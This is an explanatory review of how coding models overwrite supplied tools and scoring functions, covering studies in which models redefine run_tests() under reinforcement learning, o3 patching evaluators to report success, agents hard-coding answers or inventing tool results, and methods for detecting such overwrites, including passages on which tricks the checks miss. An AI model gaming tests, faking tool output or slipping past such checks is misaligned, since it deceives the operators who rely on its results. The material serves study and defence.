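*Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) studies bugs that appear when models adapt existing code to a new setting. One category of these bugs is the misuse of names already defined in the new setting. This supports the general idea, but the category also includes other mistakes, such as referring to the wrong variable. The rate of accidental collisions with tools remains unknown.

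The way a pipeline asks for code can make name collisions more likely. *LMPVC and Policy Bank* (Parikka and Pieters, 2025) describes a voice-controlled robot that turns each spoken command into the name of a new function. The command "Move a little down" produces a function called `move_a_little_down`. The system also stores useful functions for later, including one called `handover`. If a user said "handover", the system would ask the model to define a new function also called `handover`. If the new function tried to call the stored one, it could call itself instead.

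### Systems that ask a model to define missing functions

In some pipelines, the model is supposed to write functions that don't exist yet. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used this method to control robots. The prompt included functions for finding and moving objects, but the model could also call functions that nobody had written. For example, it could call `get_obj_bbox_area("blue block")` to get the area of a block in an image and leave the function's definition for later.

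The software then parsed the program and compared the functions it called with those already available. For each missing function, it had a model write a definition and added the result to the program's namespace. It did the same for any missing functions that the new definition called. This let the model plan a program in broad steps before filling in the details. The method solved 39.8% of the HumanEval problems, a record at the time.

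The comparison also protects existing tools, because the software never prompts the model to write `stock_level` if it is already available. But the model could still define its own `stock_level` in the main program without being prompted. Before running the code, Liang and colleagues' software rejected imports, names beginning with two underscores, and calls to `exec` or `eval`, but it allowed function definitions. The tools and the new definitions were in separate dictionaries, so the model's `stock_level` would shadow the tool, not replace it.

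The method can also hide the error when the model misspells a tool's name. If a program calls `stocklevel("bolts")`, Python would normally raise a `NameError`. A system that fills in missing functions would instead prompt the model to write `stocklevel`, and the model might write a function that returns a made-up stock count.

Later systems kept the same basic rule. *Parsel* (2022) can write a function that the program calls but does not define, using the call as a guide, and limits how many times it does this. *Incremental Learning of Humanoid Robot Behavior from Natural Interaction & Large Language Models* (Bärmann, Kartmann and colleagues, 2023) also generates only undefined functions. It inserts each new definition into the session's visible history, just before the line that needs it. This was meant to let the robot improve the function after user feedback, but it also lets the model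 see which functions it wrote itself.

Parikka and Pieters' system shows the model how to call each stored function but leaves out the function's body. This keeps prompts short, but it could confuse a model about whether a function exists. One of Liang and colleagues' prompts imported a function that did not exist yet, so that the software would generate it when needed. To the model, that function looked the same as a real tool.

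### Good reasons to redefine a tool

Sometimes an overwrite is the right thing to do. Testing is the clearest case, because a test of the reordering program should not place real orders. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025) tests code that contacts online services, and running that code directly could have sent arbitrary requests to other people's servers. It therefore uses a mock that intercepts each request and records it without sending it.

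A program may also wrap a tool, which means replacing it with a function that calls the original and adds something. This wrapper stores results so that the program does not query the database twice for the same item, a technique called caching:

```python
real_stock_level = stock_level
seen = {}

def stock_level(item):
    if item not in seen:
        seen[item] = real_stock_level(item)
    return seen[item]
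```

The count still comes from the database, but the host's call log will show one query even if the program looks up bolts ten times. The wrapper can give a wrong answer if the stock changes after the first query. *Parsel* caches the model's own responses to reduce the number of queries to the model and to keep working functions from changing unnecessarily.

A retry wrapper calls the tool again after a temporary failure. This is usually safe for `stock_level`, which only reads data, but riskier for `reorder`, because the first order may have gone through even if the reply was lost. A retry wrapper that returns 100 after three failures is no longer just a wrapper, because the 100 does not come from the tool.

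A logging wrapper records each call. A model might write a careless one like this:

```python
def stock_level(item):
    print("checking", item)
    return stock_level(item)
```

If the tools and the program share one dictionary, this function calls itself until Python raises a `RecursionError`. If the tools are in a separate global dictionary, the call inside the function finds the real tool, so the wrapper works. The caching wrapper works with one dictionary, but with two it raises a `NameError` because `seen` and `real_stock_level` are in the local one.

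A rule against all redefinition would therefore block some useful programs. A check that only looks for `def stock_level` would also fail to distinguish the caching wrapper from a function that always returns 100.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could test the five explanations by giving models the warehouse task many times and changing one part of the set-up at a time. The stock count should be random so a model cannot guess it. For each run, they would record whether the program redefined the tool's name, whether any replacement still called the original, and whether the host received a query.

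| Possible cause | Change to the set-up | Expected result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| The function looks unfinished | Show the tool's body | Fewer overwrites |
| The tool is missing or slow | Make the tool time out | More overwrites after the failure |
| The model assumes the tool doesn't exist | Show a successful call in the same session | Fewer overwrites |
| The model overlooks the tool | Repeat its description next to the task | Fewer overwrites |
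| The names collide by accident | Give the tool an unusual name, such as `wh7_stock_level` | Fewer overwrites, especially by variables |

Some of these changes would affect more than one cause. Showing the tool's body makes the prompt longer, so the comparison prompt should include a similar amount of unrelated code. Showing the body also reminds the model that the tool exists, and so does an instruction not to redefine it. The researchers could compare three prompts: one with no instruction, one with a reminder that `stock_level` is loaded and working, and one with that reminder and a ban on redefining it. The difference between the last two would show the effect of the ban. Ma and colleagues could have separated information from encouragement by adding the same encouragement to the prompt with the source code.

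The changes should also be tested together. A ban on overwriting might work when the tool is reliable but fail when the tool times out and the model has no other way to finish. If so, it might be better to let the agent report that the tool is unavailable. A model that has seen the tool's code might respond to a timeout by copying that code, producing an overwrite that still reads the real database.

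It would help to separate programs that never tried the tool from those that tried it and then replaced it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) uses a similar two-step measure for code that should follow an updated specification in the prompt. It first checks whether the code attempts to follow the update, then checks correctness only for programs that do. For the warehouse, a replacement written before any call would suggest that the function looked unfinished or was overlooked, while one written after a timeout would suggest mocking.

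The experiment would need many runs if overwriting is rare. Suppose it happens in 1% of programs and a change to the prompt doubles that to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 programs with the change and 2,300 without it, for each model.

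## Does training reward overwriting the function that scores the work?

It can, if the model's code can reach that function. Developers train models to write code partly through reinforcement learning, in which software gives each answer a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a model overwrites the function that tests its code, it can get full marks for a wrong answer, and training then makes it more likely to do the same again. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

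A `def` in generated code can replace either `stock_level` or the scoring function, because Python looks up both names in the same way. The scoring function isn't a tool in the usual sense, since the pipeline calls it and the model's program doesn't need to.

### A model that could redefine its own tests

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes the clearest controlled case. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each prompt included a problem, some starter code, and a note that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. The real `run_tests()` contained the test cases, but if the model's answer also defined a `run_tests()`, that definition replaced the real one and the pipeline ran it instead.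 The prompt did not mention that this was possible.

The three researchers published a first version of the experiment in December 2025, with three training runs of 200 steps each. At each step, the model wrote 256 answers, 16 to each of 16 problems. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, the model learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps.

The researchers then tested the trained models on new problems. In 79% of answers, the solution was wrong but passed the model's own version of the tests. In another 14%, the solution was correct and the model redefined the function anyway. The prompts in this test used other names for the function, such as `verify_answer`, so the model had learned to define whatever function the prompt named as its evaluator, not just `run_tests`.

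Models trained with the loophole closed hacked in about 0% of answers, even when the researchers later tested them with it opened. They also became better at solving the problems. The prompts in the closed version also didn't mention the scoring function, which could have contributed to the difference in hacking. But mentioning it had almost no effect on the untrained model, so the reward is the more likely explanation.

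In the 2026 version, Wong and colleagues trained the model ten times for 400 steps each, with the problems in a different order each time. All ten runs ended in reward hacking.

### When redefining pays more than solving

An answer earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test in whichever `run_tests()` the pipeline ran. Assuming that the code compiles, there are five possible outcomes:

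| The model's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct solution, tests left alone | 3.5 |
| Wrong solution, tests left alone | 0.5 |
| Correct solution that passes the model's own tests | 3.5 |
| Wrong solution that passes the model's own tests | 3.5 |
| Solution that fails the model's own tests | 0.5 |

Let p be the chance that the model solves a problem, and q the chance that its answer passes the tests it wrote itself. The average rewards are then

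leaving the tests alone: 0.5 + 3p

redefining the tests: 0.5 + 3q

Redefining the function therefore earns a higher average reward whenever q is greater than p. At the start of training, the model solved about 20% of the problems, so leaving the tests alone earned an average of 1.1 points. By the time hacking became dominant, the model solved about 35%, which would earn an average of 1.55. A replacement that checks nothing always passes, so it earns 3.5.

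A wrong answer that replaces the tests never gets more reward than a correct answer. Replacing the tests gets a higher average reward only because the model often fails to find the correct answer. A model that solved every problem would get the same reward as one that always replaced the tests, and the scoring would not discourage it from redefining the function as well. This is consistent with the 14% of answers that were correct but replaced the tests anyway.

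### Why models do not always learn the hack

Hacking was less common on easier problems. Wong and colleagues repeated the training on a set where the model initially solved 49% of the problems, and six of the ten runs ended in hacking, compared with all ten on the hard set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. The difference in the number of runs could partly be chance, but the delay was statistically significant. Doubling the length of the easy runs to 800 steps hardly changed the results, so the easier problems had not simply postponed the hacking.

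Average rewards alone can't explain why four runs avoided it. At a 49% success rate, leaving the tests alone earns 1.97 points, still far less than 3.5. The rest of the explanation probably lies in how the training uses the rewards. The method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

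Suppose one of 16 answers successfully redefines `run_tests()` and the other 15 leave it alone. On a hard problem where all 15 fail, the hack gets an A of about 3.9 and is the only answer that training reinforces. On an easier problem where 8 of the 15 succeed, the hack and the eight correct answers each get an A of about 0.9. If all 15 succeed, every answer has the same reward, so A is zero and training doesn't reinforce the hack.

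The same calculation suggests that training does not easily remove this behaviour. Once all 16 answers successfully redefine the tests, A is zero for all of them, and the reward no longer pushes the model towards solving the problem. In some of the 2025 runs, correct answers that also redefined the tests became rarer late in training, while wrong answers that redefined them became more common.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tested the role of difficulty more directly, using the same reward values and letting two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, rewrite `run_tests()`. In five runs with each model, hacking appeared, faded and came back. From the first step, many answers rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed (q was low) because the new tests contained real checks that the model's own solution could not pass. After about 10 steps, the models mostly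 left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems. They earned little reward that way, and after about 25 steps they returned to rewriting the tests, now with versions that could not fail.

Phi-4-mini kept solving the easier problems and never returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and did return. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could influence each training step, from 50 down to 10. Hacking returned sooner at lower limits. This is stronger evidence than comparing easy and hard problems, because the problems stayed the same and only the reward for solving them became scarcer.

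A model also has to happen to try a hack before training can reinforce it. If Qwen3-4B's starting rate of 0.09% held during training, it would have made about one attempt every four or five steps. That was apparently enough for training to reinforce the hack, because the prompt named the function and the same trick worked on every problem.

EleutherAI, an open research group, got very different results with larger models from the same family. *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of scoring flaw. Each problem's description contained a disguised hint about its flaw. The group tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one run, the measure of hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and some of that increase came from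 faulty programs that were not hacks but passed because the tests were incomplete. The models learned faster only when the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks.

The number of different flaws may explain much of the contrast with `run_tests()`. A model that found one of EleutherAI's flaws could not use the same trick on most other problems, so each success taught it less. EleutherAI suspected that Qwen 3 models don't easily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. To test this, it fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types of hack and then gave them problems with the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When the prompt didn't ask, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

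Developers often fine-tune a model on sample answers before reinforcement learning, and those samples can also affect whether it learns to hack its reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which describes a small testbed for reward hacking, researchers removed every hacked answer from the samples used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they then ran the same reinforcement learning as before, hacking stayed near zero throughout. A few hacked samples could therefore help one model find a loophole that another misses.

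### What finished models do

Models can still hack a test after training, when it gives them no reward. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes this as evidence that they learned to cheat during training. The main example in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from that year. On two tasks, o3's code overwrote part of the scoring while the program ran. In a programming-contest task, it monkey-patched the evaluator to always report success. In the other, it changed how Python compared the model's output with the correct answer, so that every comparison came out equal.

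METR found reward hacking of any kind in 0.7% of runs by an early version of o3 on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggested several possible reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench, the model could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. METR probably missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

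In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models longer jobs, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. Every job had an honest solution, but the models could also take shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Of Thaman's six categories of exploit, only tampering includes replacing functions or editing the scoring code. The most common exploits were faking or skipping steps (31%) and taking answers from files that were not part of the task (24%). Tampering was the most common category for o3, which used exploits in 11.8% of runs.

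One of Thaman's comparisons is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model. Reinforcement learning played a much larger part in R1-Zero's later training. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four groups of tasks. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

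Here too, models took shortcuts more often on harder tasks. Thaman made versions of the tasks that took more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude is too small to be reliable by itself, but the pattern across all the models is unlikely to be chance.

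Simple changes to the environment removed most of the exploits. Thaman protected the scoring files, limited which other files the model could read, checked each step and varied the intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that the models completed barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). The exploit rates include only exploits that Thaman's automatic rules could recognise, so they might miss new kinds. Running the scorer outside the model's reach is a stronger version of the same idea.

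Access to the tests doesn't always lead to tampering. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents hard contest problems in a folder where they could edit both the test cases and the script that ran them. The main comparison covered Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 145 problems with fair tests, the agents modified the testing files in only one of 435 runs. In four other runs, they wrote known test answers into their solutions.

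Another nine problems had unfair tests, which rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. On these problems, the agents hard-coded known answers in 9 of 27 runs, although they never modified the tests. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier comparison of p and q, since an honest solution to some of these problems had almost no chance of passing.

Gabor and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no clear overall trend in hacking. Hacking became less common in successive Anthropic reasoning models, but those models also solved more of the problems, so they may instead hack on harder tasks that the benchmark does not include. GPT-5 hacked in 0.7% of runs on fair problems in their test, while METR later found hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs, or 2.3%. Gabor and colleagues suggest that METR's more complex tasks may explain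 the difference.

The rates are much higher when a task has no honest solution. Anthropic reports such tests in its system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when instructed not to hack. The older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% without the instruction and 37.5% with it. These rates don't show how often either model would hack an ordinary task. They are also no longer current, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 introduced a more capable model in September.

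### When the same code is innocent

A model could redefine `run_tests()` without trying to cheat. Programmers often add a short test below a solution, and a model might copy that habit. It might also read the prompt's mention of `run_tests()` as a request to write the function. If its version checked two examples from the problem statement, the code could be identical to code written to cheat.

The 2025 experiment included a partial check for misunderstanding. In one variation, the prompt explained that `run_tests()` checks test cases and raises an error if any of them fails. The trained model still hacked in about 21% of answers, down from 79%. The researchers ran this variation only once, so the drop may be due to chance. The vague wording of the original prompt may also have caused some of the redefinitions.

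The reward does not depend on why the model redefined the tests. Suppose a model adds its own tests out of habit, and its wrong solution happens to pass them. It earns 3.5 points, and training makes similar answers more likely. If its tests are strict enough to catch the mistake, it earns only 0.5. Training therefore favours tests that cannot fail, even if the model first redefined them out of habit. Wu and Tang's models changed in this way, from writing tests with real checks to writing tests that always passed.

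If training doesn't reward an overwrite, it doesn't push the model to make the overwrite more deceptive. Gemini was the only agent that modified a testing file on EvilGenie's fair problems, and it did so after running into what it thought was a fault in the test script. Its edits also removed the time limit, so Gabor and colleagues counted this as reward hacking, but its solution was correct and passed the original tests. In several other runs, Gemini deleted test files after its solutions had passed. Gabor and colleagues attributed this to training that taught it to clean up its own files, and did not count it as hacking because deleting them could not improve the score.

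A model's own words sometimes help to separate the cases. When METR asked o3 whether one of its hacking plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted. Thaman found that models explained their exploits 72% of the time when their reasoning was visible, often describing them as ordinary ways to save time.

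A more direct test would change only the reward. Researchers could train two copies of a model with the same prompts and the same mention of `run_tests()`, but let redefining that function affect the score of only one copy. The reward would be the cause if only that copy learned to redefine the function, while habit or confusion would be the better explanation if both did it equally often.

Training could also reward a model for overwriting an ordinary tool, depending on what the scorer checks. Suppose the real `stock_level` times out in 30% of runs, and the scorer gives one point for any finished stock report. A model that uses the real tool earns 0.7 points on average, while one that makes up a count earns 1. If the scorer instead compares the report with the database, a made-up count earns a point only when it happens to be right. None of these experiments trained a model with such a tool,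 so it is unknown whether a model that learned to replace its tests would also replace `stock_level`.

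## How often does it happen, and how can it be detected?

No published study counts how often agents overwrite their tools in ordinary use, and the benchmarks that compare code with JSON calls do not report it. The issue trackers of agent frameworks contain a few cases. In one, a developer complained that models often ignored instructions not to redefine the types they had been given. In the developer's example, the prompt told the model to use a helper called `double_count` and to raise an exception called `NotHandled` if the input was malformed. The model's program defined its own versions of both. Python treats two exception classes as different even if they share a name, so code written to catch the original `NotHandled` would have missed the new one.

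The case shows that models sometimes redefine supplied names even when told not to. But the claim that this happens "often" was one developer's impression. Issue trackers contain only the cases someone noticed, and people are likely to miss an overwrite that causes no error.

### The nearest measurements

Three studies from 2026 measured how often models changed code they should have left alone. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built about 7,400 test cases from 115 real software projects. They ran the agents OpenHands, smolagents and Agno, each with three models, including GPT-5, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of these models are now more than a year old.

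In one group of tasks, the agent had to write the body of a single function. The share of cases with unintended changes to the surrounding code ranged from 0.2% for Claude Code to 21.5% for smolagents with Qwen3-Coder-30B. Do and colleagues also report unintended changes to the function itself in up to 59.3% of cases, but this counts only changes to the docstring, the description inside the function, because the agent was supposed to write the rest. Rewording a docstring doesn't normally change what a function does.

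In another group of tasks, the agent had to run or test an existing function, which is closer to calling a tool. Eight of the ten combinations of agent and model never changed the function's body, and the highest rate was 3.5%, for OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, agents often created files that the task didn't require, as Claude Code did in 79% of cases. If an agent had written its own version of the function in one of those files and run that instead, this measure would not have counted it.

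Instructions alone did little to prevent changes to functions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a list of rules in the prompt moved the rate across all tasks from 11.9% to 11.7% in smolagents and from 16.9% to 18.6% in OpenHands. When Do and colleagues combined guidelines with narrower editing tools and chose both to suit each task, the rate fell to 0.3% in smolagents and 10.7% in OpenHands. OpenHands agents could still use the general file editor and the command line, which may explain why their rate fell less.

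These were all edits to files, which a reviewer can find by comparing each file with its original. A `def stock_level` in a running program changes what that name refers to in memory but leaves the tool's file unchanged.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested newer models. They built 40 small Python projects, each with an instruction file for the agent to read before starting work. The file specified conventions, such as using `print` for messages, that differed from those in the project's working code. They asked the agents only to add a feature. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each attempted every project twice.

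Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs. Xu and Wu counted a run as a rewrite if it removed at least 20 lines from existing Python files, and the median rewrite removed 198 lines from nine files. When they restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, Codex had replaced a type called `Column` with plain strings, so the tests could no longer import `Column`. Codex mentioned the conflict between the file and the code in its final reply in only 2 of the 20 runs. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and never rewrote existing code, although its new code mostly followed the file.

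Every project contained a deliberate contradiction, and Codex was following a written instruction, so its 25% rate is not an estimate of how often agents overwrite tools. The rewrites stopped when Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instructions telling the agent to follow the existing code in such cases. A tool with an outdated description could create a similar conflict, though the experiment did not test this. If `stock_level` was described as returning a record but actually returned a number, a model might write its own version to match the description.

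Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the highest rates, in *LiveFMBench*. They gave open models C programs containing assertions, which are statements that should hold at a particular point in a program. The models had to add annotations that would let a verification tool prove the assertions, without changing the program or the assertions. To check for changes, they compared the syntax tree of each answer, which represents the structure of code and ignores spacing, with that of the original, and looked for every original assertion. Between 8.7% and 72.8% of answers failed this check, depending on the model and the set of programs.

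Some of the changes were harmless, such as defining a constant differently. Others made the task easier. One assertion required every element of an array to be zero, and a model rewrote it to allow some elements to be one. This resembles overwriting a scorer, because the answer had to satisfy the assertion. The verification tool accepted the answers in both examples. When Xu and colleagues stopped counting answers that had changed the program or its assertions, the models' success rates fell by about 20% on average.

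These models returned the whole program along with their annotations, so they could change a line by miscopying it, whereas a program that calls `stock_level` needs only the tool's name. The rates in the three studies range from zero to 73% and depend heavily on the task, so they are a poor guide to how often agents overwrite tools. Anyone who runs an agent would have to measure that rate directly.

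### Listing the names a program changes

An operator who stores the agent's programs can begin by scanning them for tool names. Python's `ast` module parses a program into a syntax tree without running it:

```python
import ast

tools = {"stock_level", "reorder"}

def names_bound(source):
    names = set()
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(node, (ast.FunctionDef, ast.AsyncFunctionDef, ast.ClassDef)):
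            names.add(node.name)
        elif isinstance(node, ast.Name) and isinstance(node.ctx, (ast.Store, ast.Del)):
            names.add(node.id)
        elif isinstance(node, ast.arg):
            names.add(node.arg)
        elif isinstance(node, ast.alias):
            names.add((node.asname or node.name).split(".")[0])
    return names

flagged = names_bound(program) & tools
```

The function collects the names of functions and classes that the program defines, variables that it assigns or deletes, function parameters and imports. The last line keeps only those that are also tool names. A complete version would cover a few rarer constructs, such as the name after `as` in an `except` clause. Do and colleagues used a similar analyser to list the imports, variables, classes and functions in their agents' code.

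The scan misses `warehouse.stock_level = fake`, because that line changes a module's attribute and does not bind a name. Another rule could catch it, but `setattr(warehouse, "stock_level", fake)` has the same effect and contains the tool's name only as text, which a program could build from pieces while it runs. `from inventory import *` appears in the list only as an asterisk, so the operator would have to look inside the module to find the names it imports. The scan also misses a function that does the tool's job under a new name, such as `get_stock`.

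In a persistent session like the one from Mao and colleagues, the operator has to scan every piece of code, including any that ended in an error, and keep a running list of changed names.

Some flags will be false alarms. The line `from warehouse import stock_level` binds the tool's name, but the program may be importing the real tool. A class can have a method called `stock_level` without affecting calls to the tool. A function that never uses the tool may have a local variable with the same name, and a `def` may be in a branch that never runs. If a tool has a common name such as `search`, false alarms could easily outnumber real overwrites. The scan also flags harmless replacements such as the caching wrapper.

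### Checking the names after the run

The host can also save a reference to each tool before the program runs and check afterwards whether the name still refers to it:

```python
original = namespace["stock_level"]
original_code = original.__code__

try:
    exec(program, namespace)
finally:
    changed = (namespace.get("stock_level") is not original
               or original.__code__ is not original_code)
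```

The `finally` block makes the check run even if the program fails. The comparison uses `is`, which tests whether two names refer to the same object. This is safer than `==`, because a program can define objects that compare equal to anything. The check also compares `__code__`, which holds a function's compiled body, because a program can replace the body while keeping the same function object.

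This check catches some overwrites that the scan misses, including those from `import *`. But the host has to look everywhere the program could find the tool. If the tools and the program's own definitions are in separate dictionaries, the tool's entry may be unchanged while the program's own `stock_level` hides it. If the tools are in a module, the host must check `warehouse.stock_level` as well. If each program runs in a fresh process, the host must check before that process ends, because the namespace disappears with it.

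The check misses temporary changes. Python's standard mocking library can replace a function for a few lines and then restore it, so the name refers to the real tool again by the end. The check also misses a `stock_level` defined inside another function, because that definition isn't in the global namespace.

Caching wrappers cause false alarms here too, and so does a program that ends with `stock_level = stock_level("bolts")`. Reloading the `warehouse` module also triggers the check, because Python creates new function objects from the same source code.

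### Comparing the answer with the call log

The scan and the name check can show that a program changed a name, but the operator needs the host's call log to tell whether the real tool ran.

An agent's own account of its tool calls is not enough to show that they happened. *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025) describes an experiment where DeepSeek-R1 could use a tool to look up functions in an optimisation library. The model's output occasionally included reports of calls it hadn't made, with invented results. Printed output can also mislead. In the benchmark test from Patel and colleagues, a program could imitate a call by printing the expected text.

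The host should log each tool call when it runs the real function. Monty, a Python interpreter from Pydantic, calls back into the host's code whenever a program reaches an external function, so the host can record the tool's name, arguments and result at that point.

A tool call that must run, such as one at the top level outside any loop or branch, should have at least one entry in the log if the program finishes. If it has none, the program probably called something other than the tool. Comparing the number of calls in the program's text with the number of log entries does not work well, because a single call inside a loop over 50 items should produce 50 entries, and a call in a branch that never runs should produce none.

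Starting from the agent's answer is often easier. If the agent reports 100 bolts, the operator looks in the log for a query about bolts that returned 100. If the log contains no query about bolts, or only one that returned 12, the reported number did not come from the tool. This check works even if the program gave its replacement for the tool a new name.

The method is harder to apply when the answer contains no tool results. If the agent says only that no orders are needed, the operator has to work out the right decision from the logged counts. A program can also report the real count but use a false one to decide whether to order, as in the earlier example where functions and top-level code called different versions of `stock_level`. The method can also raise a false alarm when the agent reuses a count from an earlier turn or reports a total that no single call returned.

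The table shows what the host would find for six programs that report the number of bolts if it checked both the global name and the `warehouse` module after each run.

| What the program does | Scan of the code | Check after the run | Call log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines and calls a `stock_level` that returns 100 | Flagged | Flagged | No query for bolts |
| Wraps the tool in a cache | Flagged | Flagged | A query with the right count |
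| Replaces the tool with `setattr` | Missed | Flagged | No query for bolts |
| Defines a false `stock_level`, calls it, then restores the tool | Flagged | Missed | No query for bolts |
| Writes and calls its own `get_stock` | Missed | Missed | No query for bolts |
| Calls the tool, gets 12 and prints 100 | Missed | Missed | A query that returned 12 |

Checking the log is the only way to catch all five false counts without also flagging the harmless wrapper. But the log looks the same for the first, third, fourth and fifth programs, so the operator would need the other checks, or the code itself, to tell what went wrong in each.

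### Three rates from the same 200 programs

A claim that agents overwrite tools in some percentage of programs could mean several things. Suppose the warehouse's agent writes 200 programs that each decide which items to reorder, and 12 of them, or 6%, redefine `stock_level`.

Five of those 12 programs never call their new version. Three define it for a test that doesn't run, and two store a count under the tool's name and make no further calls. The other seven call their own version, a rate of 3.5%.

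Two of those seven use a caching wrapper and get the right counts. Another two use a function that always returns 100, but only for items that are well stocked, so they make the right decisions by luck. The last three fail to order items that the warehouse needs, so the rate of changed answers is 1.5%.

Each rate requires a different measurement. The scan and the check after the run can find most redefinitions, but someone has to remove the false alarms. The operator can find out whether a program called its own version of the tool with Python's `sys.setprofile`, which can record every function call and the code that it ran. To see whether the answer changed, the operator can run the program again with the real tool and compare the answers. Both runs should use the same copy of the database, since the stock may change between runs.

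The rates also depend on what the operator divides by. If only 120 of the 200 programs needed a stock count, the rate of changed answers among those programs would be 2.5%. If the agent writes ten programs for each task, and each program has an independent 1.5% chance of a changed answer, about 14% of tasks would contain at least one changed answer.

Even 200 programs give only a rough estimate. With three changed answers in 200, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%.

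### When a test finds no cases

Suppose instead that none of the 200 programs gave a changed answer. The true rate could still be above zero. If each program has a probability p of a changed answer, the chance of seeing none in n independent programs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 200 programs, the upper bound is about 1.5%, the same as the rate of changed answers in the invented example. An agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of completing 200 programs without a changed answer. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 programs without a case.

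Claude Code never rewrote existing code in the 80 runs where Xu and Wu left out their extra sentence. If the runs were independent, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 3.7% on how often it does so under those conditions.

The runs probably weren't independent, because each project appeared twice. Codex CLI's 20 rewrites came from only 12 projects, so it must have rewritten code both times in eight of them. If each run had an independent 25% chance of a rewrite, the expected number would be two or three. If the second run on a project always had the same result as the first, Claude Code's 80 runs would provide no more information than 40, and the upper bound on its rewrite rate would be about 7%. An operator will therefore learn more from 200 different tasks than from 20 tasks repeated ten times.

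The bound also assumes that the checks find every case. If they find only 80%, the upper bound for 200 programs rises from 1.5% to about 1.9%, or 3/(0.8 × 200). The bound applies only to the conditions tested. If `stock_level` worked in all 200 runs, the result would not show what the agent does when the database is down.

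## Do models notice when a trusted name leads to the wrong code?

Models often don't notice, and noticing doesn't reliably stop them from running the wrong code. The best evidence comes from a related problem called module shadowing, in which Python loads a file from the agent's working folder instead of the trusted module with the same name. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 models handled it. No comparable study covers tools that the model itself overwrites.

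### How a file can take a module's place

When a program runs `import warehouse`, Python searches a list of folders, called the import path, and loads the first module it finds with that name. According to the Python documentation's *Command line and environment*, the first folder on the list is normally the one containing the script, or the current folder if the code arrives through the command line or standard input. The standard library, the collection of modules that comes with Python, is further down. Python can therefore load a local file instead of the standard module with the same name.

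An agent could cause this by accident. If it saves a script for a stock report as `warehouse.py`, later programs in that folder may import the script instead of the real `warehouse` module. Yang and colleagues instead planted the file in their experiment, as an attacker might in a project that the agent downloads.

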